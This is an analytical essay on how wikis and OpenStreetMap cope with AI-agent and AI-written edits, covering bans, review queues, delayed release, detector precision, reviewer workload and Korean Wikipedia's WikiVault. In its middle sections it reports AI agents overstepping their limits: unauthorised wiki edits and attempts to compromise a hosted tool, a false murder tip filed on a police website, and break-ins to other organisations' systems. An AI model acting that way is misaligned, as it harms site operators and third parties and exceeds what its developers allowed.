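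Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, took a similar position on agents in June 2026. In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, he said that AI would not be allowed to edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough". He thought newer models made things up less often but were still "very, very bad" in this respect. He did think agents could be useful for alerting editors to obscure news they would otherwise miss. An agent could then make any number of suggestions, and unread ones would not harm the article. Wales sits on the Wikimedia Foundation's board, but the editors write the rules, so his statement is influential but not binding.

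A ban is weak because it binds only people who admit to using AI or get caught. The guideline doesn't add a check for AI text before an edit goes live, so patrollers still have to enforce it after publication, and they have to be fairly sure. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone doesn't justify a sanction. Patrollers should instead look at whether the text meets Wikipedia's content rules and at the editor's other recent edits, which means they still have to check the claims.

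The ban still helps because honest editors will mostly follow it, leaving patrollers with less AI text to deal with. When an editor admits to using a chatbot, patrollers can also remove the text without first showing that each statement in it is false, much as OpenStreetMap's patrollers can revert an undiscussed import that contains no errors. David Lovett, a veteran editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the rule still wasn't strict enough. But a stricter rule would have the same problem with editors who don't disclose that they used AI.

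### Holding edits back from readers

A wiki can also let anyone edit but delay showing the edits to readers. English Wikipedia does this on selected pages through pending changes, a form of the flagged revisions described earlier. It holds back edits by new or unregistered users. German Wikipedia applies a similar system to nearly all its articles.

Holding edits for review protects readers from obscenities and blanked pages, which reviewers recognise at a glance. It offers less protection against a fluent paragraph containing a false claim, because reviewers only check quickly for vandalism, libel, copied text and other obvious problems. Edits from established accounts also usually skip the queue. To catch agents' edits, the wiki would have to hold edits from all agent accounts, however old, and it would need to know which accounts those were.

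A bigger problem is that the queue can keep growing. Suppose agents send a wiki 1,000 edits a day and volunteers can check 800. If the wiki publishes edits before review, 200 unchecked edits go live every day. If it holds them for review, the queue grows by 200 a day, and after a month 6,000 edits are waiting, most of them probably fine. The volunteers have the same amount of work either way, but when edits are held, readers see fewer bad edits and miss the good ones still waiting, and reviewers come under pressure to approve edits quickly. A wiki could stop the queue from growing by capping the number of edits each operator may have waiting. An operator limited to 50 waiting edits would then have a reason to check the agent's work before submitting it.

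In 2023 a candidate for the board of the OpenStreetMap Foundation proposed that the project release only data that had stayed in the map for 24 hours or for seven days. Mappers would still see and correct the live map, while companies and the public would get the older copy. No queue for approval would build up, because the data would be released when the time was up, whether or not anyone had looked at it.

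Going by the reversal times given earlier, a one-day delay would have kept about 32 of the 51 recorded cases of map vandalism out of the released data. Even a seven-day delay would have let through about a sixth of the features vandalised in the Pokémon GO wave. On Wikipedia's US election articles, a one-day delay would have stopped at least three-quarters of the edits that people eventually reverted. A delay gives patrollers more time but adds no checking, so it doesn't stop bad edits that nobody notices.

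Delaying the release also has drawbacks. If a flood destroys a bridge, drivers using the delayed copy won't see the closure until the next day or week. If vandalism slips through, the correction has to wait too, unless patrollers can release it early. Patrollers hear about some damage through complaints from local people, but those who use only the delayed copy would no longer notice it while it was fresh. The proposal makes more sense for a company that redraws its maps monthly than for a rescue team. Agents that consult a knowledge base could also read the delayed copy by default, which would at least slow the spread of one agent's mistake to the others.

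### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

All these community controls depend on the agent's operator either coming forward or getting caught. Nobody came forward about the agents on Wikimedia's wikis that the foundation attributes to OpenAI. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, had her team look for unauthorised agents after she read news reports of similar activity elsewhere.

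Nearly all the edits her team found were tests in "sandboxes", pages set aside for trying things out. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the foundation called these potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that anyone had broken into its systems or data.

The foundation's evidence on server costs is stronger than its evidence on damage to articles, and volunteers can't recover those costs by reverting edits. The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May. Bot Mutiny reports that the foundation had already recorded a 50% rise in bandwidth use since 2024, which it attributed to bots in general.

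English Wikipedia's bot policy would allow a few test edits in a sandbox without approval if they were rare enough. The changes to the citation tool are harder to excuse. Deckelmann worried about what could have happened and about the effort of tracing the agents. Patrollers had little reason to help trace them, because people constantly type nonsense into sandboxes and an agent's test looks like anyone else's.

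At a minimum, Deckelmann wants AI companies to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify, so that the owners can choose how those systems interact with their services. One way to do this would be to put a consistent label on every request, naming the operator. The foundation could then let a company's agents read articles but not edit them, or limit how many queries they send. Dishonest operators could leave the label off, and nobody can force one onto every agent that runs on a freely downloadable model. But a handful of companies run very large numbers of agents and have reputations and money to lose, so requiring them to label requests would cover a lot of traffic.

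OpenAI didn't answer requests for comment on the findings. Greig reports that on the day the foundation published them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. That trade is less reasonable for a non-profit that pays for the extra servers and had no say in it, though it may be reasonable for society as a whole. Greig also reports that senators from both parties had suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause, which would move some of the cost back to the companies.

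### How late developers found out

A developer, unlike a website, has records of the instructions its agents received and what they did on every site, so in principle it could notice an unwanted edit before any patroller. In the cases that developers have described so far, they took months to notice.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions it had not intended its Claude models to take. One of the report's four categories is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In the best-known example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's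 *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. An ordinary filter had therefore limited the harm before Anthropic gave any warning. The police were not reassured, and pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Readers can't review and correct a tip line's history as patrollers can a wiki's, and if a false tip did reach detectives, they would lose time that a revert could not restore. Anthropic could have avoided this particular problem by running the test on saved copies of web pages.

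Anthropic's earlier search for more serious incidents shows how a developer can miss things in its own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and those tests included a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

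| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude gains access to another organisation's system | January 2026 | August 2026, when Anthropic found it | About 7 months |
| Claude sends a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 7 October 2026, when Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| Heavy traffic from agents Wikimedia attributes to OpenAI | Around the May 2026 outage | 5 October 2026, when the foundation published its findings | About 5 months |

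Comparing these delays with patrollers' reversal times would be unfair, because developers found some of the cases by going back to look for misses, and because the delays include the time taken to report an event as well as to find it. Still, a wiki can't rely on a warning that takes months to arrive.

Anthropic assessed its own model's misbehaviour and judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. That fits the false tip, but outsiders can't check the judgment for most of the other cases because the report doesn't name the affected organisations. Anthropic gives decent reasons for leaving the names out: the organisations asked it to, and some of their systems may still be vulnerable. It also says it notified every government agency involved.

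OpenAI's record gives more cause for doubt. In September 2026 it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. But CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that the company admitted what had happened on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported the story. Volunteer researchers then kept finding more affected sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). In a statement carried by Euronext, OpenAI said its own review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale" of its agents' earlier breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. That wording does not rule out many smaller incidents like those on Wikimedia's sites.

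Outside investigators can help only if they see enough. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. OpenAI set the terms of their review, according to Fortune (2026). The review covered roughly the week of the breach, left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards, and allowed the researchers a few days in the company's offices. Looking further back is expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity. Preventing the agents from writing to other people's sites would probably have cost far less.

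### What the law requires developers to disclose

OpenAI has said that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such incidents. This is largely true of small incidents, but some laws cover serious ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that cause death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

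A sandbox edit and a false tip caught by a spam filter both fall far below these thresholds, so Anthropic's message to the Philadelphia police appears to have been voluntary, at least under these three laws. Other laws may apply when an agent breaks into a system or exposes personal data, but most unwanted edits do neither. Reports under the three laws also go to government offices, while the people who run the wiki are the ones who need to know about a bad edit.

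A more modest and direct duty would suit wikis better. An operator that discovered unapproved edits would have to send the site a list of the accounts, pages and times within a few days, however trivial the edits seemed. The site would then not have to compile its own list, as the Wikimedia Foundation had to, and volunteers could decide which edits mattered and revert them.

Such lists would still come from the companies with the most reason to leave things out. Labels would also help here, because a wiki could compare a company's list with the labelled edits in its own history. If the company is honest, the two should match, and the foundation could ask about any labelled edit missing from the list.

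## The case for letting software screen edits first

Even if a company hands over a complete list of its agents' edits, someone still has to check them. Wikidata alone receives about ten edits a second, according to *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers can't look at each one. Supporters of screening want software to undo obvious vandalism and rank the rest by risk, so that people can start with the edits most likely to be bad.

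The Wikimedia Foundation took this position in its 2025 AI strategy, promising patrollers and moderators "AI-assisted workflows that automate tedious tasks" in an announcement quoted by The Living Library. According to Maginative's *Wikipedia Says It Will Use AI to Empower Editors, Not Replace Them*, the foundation chose to equip moderators against misinformation before building features that might speed up writing. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the strategy, describes a focus on tools that guide editors towards competent articles or help existing editors manage more content. This order of priorities makes sense, because a tool that helped people write faster would also give patrollers more to check.

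### From an edit to a score

Screening software relies on features, which are facts about an edit that a program can measure. Ovid, a vandalism detector for OpenStreetMap, uses about two dozen. Some describe the changeset, such as how many objects it deletes, how large an area it covers and how long its comment is. Others describe the account, such as its age and how many weeks it has been active. The rest describe each edited object, such as how many people had previously edited it and whether its name changed.

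Developers train a model on past edits that people have judged. The model learns which combinations of features usually accompany vandalism and gives each new edit a score, often between 0 and 1. The Tarnley changeset would probably score high, because a brand-new account changed 41 names and made no other edits.

The project then decides what to do at each score. Suppose it automatically reverts edits that score above 0.95 and sends those between 0.6 and 0.95 to patrollers, highest first. Edits below 0.6 stay live, and patrollers check them only if they have time. Raising the 0.95 threshold protects more good edits from wrongful reverts but leaves more vandalism for patrollers. Lowering the 0.6 threshold catches more bad edits and makes the queue longer.

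The University of Pennsylvania's STiki scores Wikipedia edits as they arrive and shows the likely vandalism to volunteers, who make every decision. Their verdicts improve later scores. Automoderator, a Wikimedia Foundation tool, instead reverts any edit that scores above a threshold the community can set, according to its developers on Wikimedia Phabricator. They have also considered a second threshold at which the tool would only tag an edit or notify someone, and they want moderators to be able to switch the tool off quickly if it starts reverting good edits.

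Software could also approve edits. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, holds suggested edits from less established users until reviewers approve them. In *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) propose automatically accepting low-risk edits if no reviewer acts within a waiting period. This would keep the queue from growing without limit but also let through any harmful edit that looked routine.

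### Why rare vandalism produces so many false alarms

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of bad edits that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged edits that are bad. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because patrollers still have to read every edit.

Mapbox estimated that 0.2% of edits to OpenStreetMap are vandalism. At that rate, 100,000 edits would include 200 bad ones and 99,800 good ones. A detector that catches 80% of the bad edits would flag 160. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the good edits, that adds 4,990 false alarms, so only about 3% of the flagged edits would be bad.

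| Share of good edits wrongly flagged | Good edits flagged | Bad edits flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14,970 | 160 | 1% |
| 5% | 4,990 | 160 | 3% |
| 1% | 998 | 160 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 160 | 62% |

The bottom row is optimistic, because a threshold strict enough to spare nearly all good edits usually misses more bad ones too.

Low precision is tolerable when people decide what to revert. With a 5% error rate, patrollers would review roughly one edit in 20 and still find 80% of the vandalism. But if the software reverted everything it flagged, it would undo 31 good edits for every bad one.

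Wikimedia's own data shows the same effect. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives test results for a revert-risk model, which predicts whether someone will revert an edit. The tests covered edits to more than 25 Wikipedias from August 2024 onwards. Staff set a separate threshold for each edition so that the model flagged about 15% of the edits that nobody had reverted. The percentages below follow from staff's counts.

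| Wikipedia edition | Reverted edits as a share of all edits | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Lithuanian | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| Japanese | 2.7% | 56% | 9% |
| Malay | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

The model flagged the same share of reverted edits on German and Urdu Wikipedia. But reverts are about 20 times rarer on Urdu Wikipedia, so 99% of the edits the model flagged there had not been reverted.

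Some of those may have been bad edits that nobody noticed, since the test counts every unreverted edit as good. Volunteers who patrol dozens or hundreds of wikis would like Automoderator to run on the small ones, which have the most to gain from screening because many have very few active patrollers of their own. The same shortage means these wikis have the fewest human decisions to test the software against, and bad edits there are more likely to be counted as good.

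### Detectors for the map

OSMWatchman is a 2020 tool for detecting vandalised buildings on OpenStreetMap. It uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its developers had no collection of real map vandalism to train it on, so they added fake vandalised buildings to map data from two places in France and two in Germany.

The detector trained on Aubervilliers, a dense French town, found all the fake vandalism in its test there, but only 18% in Stuhr, in Germany, and none in the rural areas of Lannilis and Heilsbronn. Training on Aubervilliers and Stuhr together gave recall of at least 97% in both places but left it at zero in the rural areas. Building shapes and data sources vary by place, so what looked suspicious in one town didn't in another. In Pantin, next to Aubervilliers, the detector wrongly flagged garden cabins under trees and buildings whose tags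 contained web addresses with a lot of punctuation.

In *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap*, Tempelmeier and Demidova (2022) trained Ovid on real vandalism. They searched the map's history from 2014 to 2019 for changesets whose comments mentioned vandalism, and traced the damage these had repaired. They added an equal number of other changesets chosen at random, for a total of 18,276. They never split a user's changesets between the training and test data, so the model couldn't do well on the test just by recognising users from the training data.

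Ovid reached 83% recall and 80% precision on the test part of this collection. Both figures fell to about 70% on a second collection, which included about a thousand incidents that mappers had identified by hand. OSMWatchman, retrained on the same data as Ovid, found only 32% of the vandalism in that collection.

The precision figures are much higher than patrollers would see, because half the test changesets were vandalism. Ovid's 80% precision on that test means it wrongly flagged about 20% of the good changesets. Among 100,000 ordinary changesets with 0.2% vandalism, it would flag 166 bad ones and about 20,300 good ones, so its precision would be below 1%.

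Tempelmeier and Demidova suggest that Ovid could block changesets automatically at a stricter setting, with 97% precision and 20% recall. Under ordinary conditions, Ovid would then catch 40 of the 200 bad changesets and block about 620 good ones. The figure of 620 is rough because it is based on about a dozen mistakes in the test. Even if the true error rate were five times lower, Ovid would still block three good changesets for each bad one.

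The software would be more useful for sorting the queue. On a day with 30,000 changesets, patrollers using the normal setting would read about 6,100 and find about 50 of the 60 cases of vandalism. They would skip four-fifths of the reading, though 6,100 changesets a day is still a lot for volunteers.

Ovid also depends heavily on who made the edit. Without the account features, its precision on the main test fell from 80% to 67%. Tempelmeier and Demidova argue that these features are hard for vandals to fake, because they would have to keep an account going for a long time. But an operator could have an AI agent make small, harmless edits for months with little effort. Agents that make honest mistakes are also a problem, since they can easily write long comments and use standard tags, both of which Ovid's designers treat as signs of good editing.

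### ClueBot NG and its outages

ClueBot NG has been reverting vandalism on English Wikipedia since 2010. It was trained on edits that people had labelled as constructive or vandalism, according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*. When set to wrongly revert at most 0.1% of good edits, it catches about 40% of vandalism. Raising that limit to 0.25% increases the share to about 55%.

The bot used the looser setting during its trial in 2010. Editors soon found good-faith edits that it had reverted, and they argued about whether these mistakes were acceptable. One commenter in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) worried that editors would be discouraged if they felt like "prey to a machine" and then faced a difficult appeal.

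A later analysis, *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023), found that editors undid about 16% of the bot's reverts in the early years and about 8% in June 2023. Some of the undone reverts may have been correct, since vandals can restore their own edits. The 0.1% figure is much lower because it is a share of all good edits, not of the bot's reverts.

The bot also made only 150 to 200 reverts a day in the first half of 2023, compared with 1,500 to 2,500 a day until early 2013. Its maintainer, Damian Zaremba, suspected that limits on computing power had held it back since 2022, while Wikimedia staff wondered whether edits had improved or other filters were stopping more vandalism first. Zaremba also said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model since its approval. It was trained on vandalism from 2010, so its training data includes no chatbot mistakes.

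ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as a natural experiment. The overall time to revert edits almost doubled while the bot was down. At first, a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages were reverted, but people and other tools later made the missing reverts.

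So ClueBot NG mainly saved time, which still matters because readers see vandalism until someone removes it. The outages weaken the strongest version of the case for screening, since Wikipedia's other defences eventually caught up without the bot. But those defences included other software, and edits arrived at a human pace. If agents were adding text faster than anyone could read it, an outage could leave behind bad edits that nobody ever checked.

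### ORES, Automoderator and the problem of thresholds

ORES, a scoring service from the Wikimedia Foundation, flags suspicious edits for editors to judge. Richard Nevell of Wikimedia UK stresses in the University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* that ORES "itself does not make edits". Wikidata's version, from 2016, relies mostly on facts about the account and the edit. It checks the content only in simple ways, such as whether someone changed a person's gender or date of birth.

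Checking more of the content would help with vandalism like a 2017 edit that listed Bulgaria's national anthem as the pop song "Despacito". iPhone users who asked for the anthem got the song. Trokhymovych and colleagues built Graph2Text, a possible successor to ORES that turns each changed fact into text for a language model to judge. The model is small because the system has to score ten edits a second on Wikimedia's existing computers, which had no graphics processors for the job in early 2025.

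Patrollers would have to read 29% of edits with Graph2Text, and 55% with ORES, to find 99% of the vandalism in the test data. Because past reverts can be wrong, an experienced editor also judged a sample of 1,000 edits and gave a clear verdict on 755. Graph2Text again did better than ORES on those 755. Its biggest gains were on English text, although vandalism in other languages lasts more than twice as long on Wikidata.

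Wikipedia has two newer revert-risk models, one that supports 47 languages and one that does not depend on language. Automoderator acts on their scores and has replaced the volunteer-run bot on Spanish Wikipedia.

Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Staff had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a score of 0.87 would give an error rate of about 1%. They then simulated this threshold on 4,508 edits that people made to Simple English Wikipedia in the last week of January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of them, while people and bots together had reverted only 509. Automoderator would therefore have undone at least 70 edits that they had left alone.

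Some of these may have been bad edits that people missed. But Samuel Walton's team at the foundation doubted that Simple English editors were missing many, and concluded that the Indonesian threshold probably didn't suit the Simple English wiki. OSMWatchman had a similar problem when it moved from one town to another. A project screening AI edits would need to test the threshold on its own edits, and again when a new kind of agent arrived.

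The older bots are also an unreliable alternative. The comparison listed nine Wikipedias with volunteer-run bots, but the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025, and the Portuguese one appeared to have been inactive since 2020. A tool that the foundation maintains is less likely to stop running when one volunteer loses interest.

### Losing the newcomers

Automatic reverts may drive away the people who would later become patrollers. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite 2013 research by Halfaker and others that linked reverts to newcomers leaving Wikimedia projects. Screening could therefore save patrollers' time now but leave the project with fewer patrollers in ten years.

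A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for newcomers. Suppose a bot wrongly reverts 100 of 99,800 good edits, or 0.1%. If newcomers made 5,000 of the good edits and nearly all of the 100 that were reverted, the bot would be reverting about 2% of newcomers' good edits. A newcomer who made ten good edits would have about an 18% chance of having at least one reverted.

Detectors tend to single out people without a track record. In Trokhymovych and colleagues' test, ORES flagged anonymous edits 5.7 times as often as edits from registered users. The ratio was 4.4 for Graph2Text, and 2.1 for a version that used only what the edit changed. Anonymous users commit more vandalism, so even a perfect detector would flag them more often. But the drop shows that software can rely less on who the editor is if it gets better at judging the edit.

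The version without account features was less accurate, so the team kept them. That is reasonable for ranking a queue, where a person can still recognise a good edit from a newcomer. It is harder to defend for automatic reverts, because nobody reviews the edit first. A project could use the full model to rank edits, but let software revert an edit only if its content alone looks bad.

A wrongful revert doesn't discourage an AI agent as it can a person. The project loses a good edit, but the agent's operator can resubmit it with better evidence. A wiki could therefore set a lower threshold for reverting edits from accounts labelled as agents than for reverting people's edits. This would give operators a reason to leave the label off, so the lower threshold would work only alongside penalties for hiding an agent.

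### Language models as reviewers

Most of these detectors can't tell whether a sentence is true. A large language model could, in principle, check whether the cited source supports the sentence. That would make it much more useful against the plausible errors typical of AI edits, but so far researchers have mostly tested models on other ways of judging edits.

Shanto and colleagues compared three language models with a conventional detector on 500 suggested edits to Stack Overflow. The detector caught 78% of the edits that reviewers had rejected, while GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B caught between 24% and 31%. The detector used 35 features, and the strongest signal in the wider data was how often reviewers had accepted the same person's earlier edits.

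Despite this result, language models may still be good at finding errors. In a sample of 690 rejected edits, only about a quarter introduced incorrect or harmful changes, while more than half made little improvement. A language model that accepted a trivial formatting change would have missed a rejected edit that contained no falsehood. The conventional detector also had an advantage at this setting because it flagged about half of all edits in the main test. The three language models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better.

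Models also had difficulty with Wikipedia's rules on neutral wording. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, covers a study presented in May 2026 in which models had to identify biased edits. They were right 64% of the time on a set balanced between biased and neutral edits, where guessing would give 50%. Giving a model a community's written rules may not be enough, because editors also learn from years of arguments about how to apply them.

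Even imperfect software can point people to text worth checking. Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students write for Wikipedia, uses a detector of AI-written text this way because flagged text often does not match its sources.

An AI reviewer may also share the mistakes of the AI whose edits it checks. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 statements to a wiki and 50 are false. If the reviewer catches 80% of false statements, whatever their cause, 10 remain. But if half of the 50 come from a misconception that both models picked up from the same web pages, and the reviewer catches none of those, it would miss those 25 and 5 of the others, leaving 30. Someone who knew only the reviewer's 80% success rate on ordinary errors could not predict this.

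Using a different company's model as the reviewer might help, but many models learn from much of the same text. Giving the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on either model's memory, such as the full census table behind a population figure, would probably help more. A project could also measure the problem by having people check a random sample of the edits the AI reviewer approved. If the sample contained many more false statements than the reviewer's test results predicted, the project would know to stop relying on the reviewer's approval.

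## Can volunteer review keep pace with AI writing?

Software can shorten the list of edits that people need to read, but somebody still has to read the rest. Whether volunteers have enough time for that is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose E edits arrive each day and each takes m minutes to check. If N volunteers each give h minutes a day, the load on them is:

load = (E × m) / (N × h)

At a load of 0.8, checking everything takes 80% of the volunteers' time. At any load above 1, the backlog (the edits or pages waiting for review) grows without limit.

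A healthy project might receive 800 new articles a day and have 100 volunteers who each give 50 minutes. If each article takes five minutes to check, the volunteers need 4,000 of their 5,000 minutes, a load of 0.8. AI could multiply the number of articles by ten, or reviewers could have to read the cited sources, which would raise the time per article to 30 minutes.

| Situation | Articles a day | Minutes per check | Load | Backlog after 30 days |
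|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy project | 800 | 5 | 0.8 | Little or none |
| Ten times as many articles | 8,000 | 5 | 8 | 210,000 |
| Reviewers read the sources | 800 | 30 | 4.8 | 19,000 |
| Both | 8,000 | 30 | 48 | 235,000 |

A much smaller change would cause trouble. If 5% of the 800 articles needed the 30-minute check and the rest still took five minutes, the average would be 6.25 minutes and the load exactly 1. At 10%, the load would be 1.2. Even these figures hold only if reviewers can tell which articles need the longer check.

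Waiting times also climb before the load reaches 1, because articles arrive in bursts and volunteers take days off. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average number of items waiting or under review is load / (1 − load). That is 4 at a load of 0.8, 19 at 0.95 and 99 at 0.99. With a large team sharing one queue, the rise would come later but still be steep. A project could therefore seem fine for years and then develop a long backlog after a few per cent more edits.

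Some patrolling has no queue. On Wikipedia's list of recent changes, edits that nobody opens move down the page. At a load of 8, volunteers would check at most one edit in eight, and the rest would not appear in any backlog figure.

### Why checking can cost more than writing

Reverting an edit is still cheap, but deciding whether to revert a fluent paragraph with six citations may mean finding and reading six sources.

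Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how long it took to review articles suspected of being AI-written. The organisation ran 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. About half the staff spent a month of summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited real sources that did not contain the information. Cleaning them up took far longer than the participants had probably spent writing them. Wiki Education concluded that its staff could have researched and written articles themselves in less time than it takes to verify AI-written ones.

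That comparison suggests that checking an AI article can take more work than carefully writing one by hand, which is a worse problem for reviewers than AI writing faster than people can read. The articles came from chatbots of 2022 to 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But this wouldn't reduce m much, because a reviewer has to open the same six sources whether one claim is false or none is. Better models would mainly reduce the harm done by articles that nobody checks.

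A project can instead make the writer do more of the checking. When Pangram flags text, Wiki Education now removes it from live articles and asks the participant to confirm every claim by quoting the passage that supports it. Staff can then compare a sentence with a quotation instead of searching a whole book. This approach, together with training and automatic warnings, seems to have reduced the load. Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in autumn 2025, but only 5% did.

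Wiki Education has advantages that most wikis lack. It pays its staff, and most of its participants are students whose professors can insist on an answer. No professor can do that with an AI agent's operator, but a wiki could still require agents to submit a supporting quotation with each claim. Software could check that the quotation appears in the source, so volunteers would only have to judge whether it supports the claim.

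### How much AI text is arriving

The best-known estimate of AI writing on English Wikipedia is now two years old. Bayer's *"As many as 5%" of new English Wikipedia articles* discusses a study in which Princeton researchers ran two AI detectors on 2,909 articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022. At that setting, as many as 5% of the new articles appeared to contain significant AI-generated text.

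Bayer had several doubts about the figure. The detectors often disagreed, and both flagged only 45 of the articles, or 1.5%. The 1% error rate might not hold for new articles, which differ from older ones that people have edited for years. Most of the 45 carried a warning from a moderator or a bot, such as a note that they cited no sources. Patrollers had evidently noticed something wrong with them, but the study gives no count of the AI-written articles that survived. Another study, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, put the influence of language models at only about 1% in certain categories of articles.

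More recent figures are higher but cover narrower groups. According to Wiki Education's July 2026 update, Pangram flagged just over 10% of the students' writing, down from a peak in spring 2025. That is a minimum if Pangram misses some AI text, and Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much it misses. The students matter because Wiki Education brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, but they have had more warnings about chatbots than most newcomers.

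People could copy from or cite a growing amount of AI text on the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of pages in its July 2026 sample. The figures may differ partly because the first includes AI-edited text, and a page that AI has lightly edited may show few signs of it. Neither figure measures how much of this text reaches wikis.

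### What happened on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia offers a much better measurement, because its volunteers built an AI tool that labels every edit made with it. WikiVault, available since May 2025, mainly translates articles from English. Song, Yoo and colleagues traced its use until 23 February 2026 and interviewed ten of its users for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). One of the researchers is a member of Wikimedia Korea, which funded the tool, but most of the figures come from public logs.

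Only 55 editors used WikiVault in those ten months. They created 7,607 articles with it, or 11.1% of all new articles, and added 27% of all new text. Their edits made up 0.63% of the total, so a patroller counting edits would hardly have noticed them.

Conditions were close to the best a wiki could have. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried the tool. They had to turn it on in their settings, a step meant to prevent a rush of articles that others would have to clean up. A notice told them to review every translation. Some did so carefully, while one usually published at once and planned to check later.

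Review still fell behind. One administrator told Song and colleagues that 3,366 articles remained in the category for unreviewed translations, though some may have come from other tools. Volunteers made a separate list for WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it. When the backlog persisted, an experienced editor proposed a limit on use, fearing that others would demand a complete ban on AI. On 23 February 2026, the community introduced a daily limit for each user.

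WikiVault had been producing only about 25 articles a day, a rate that a single AI agent could easily match. Even that was too many for a community that, by one editor's estimate, has about 10% as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active contributors.

Other editors also didn't seem to give the new articles extra help. In the first full week after creation, people were slightly less likely to edit a WikiVault article than a comparable one made without it. Editors removed text from WikiVault articles more often in the week of creation, but some of this may have been the creators tidying up their own translations.

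The Korean volunteers kept using AI and regained some control by reducing E, the number of articles arriving. They could do this because the tool was their own and they knew who was using it. A per-user limit would be much less effective against an operator who could open ten accounts.

### The queue on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia had trouble keeping up with new articles before AI text was common. The two lead coordinators of its new-page patrol and a former coordinator wrote in The Signpost (September 2022) that more than 700 people had the right to review new articles, but only around 100 were moderately active, and about 25 did most of the work. They reported that between 750 and 1,000 articles arrived every day. All three were asking the Wikimedia Foundation for better software, so they had reason to emphasize the strain.

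If those 25 volunteers checked 400 articles a day, each would check 16. At five minutes an article, that would take each of them 80 minutes a day. If they had to read the sources and needed 30 minutes an article, it would take eight hours a day.

The queue rises and falls with the effort of a few people. It shrank slightly in September 2022 because one reviewer had returned after several months away with burnout, according to The Signpost. A patrollers' newsletter from January 2023, posted on Wikipedia's *User talk:Wittylama*, reported that a drive had cut the backlog from 9,700 articles to zero, after which it began to grow again. One reviewer had checked 28,302 articles during 2022, nearly 80 a day. By September 2023, according to Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter*, 11,300 articles were waiting, about two weeks' worth of arrivals, along with 15,600 redirects (pages that only send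 readers to another page).

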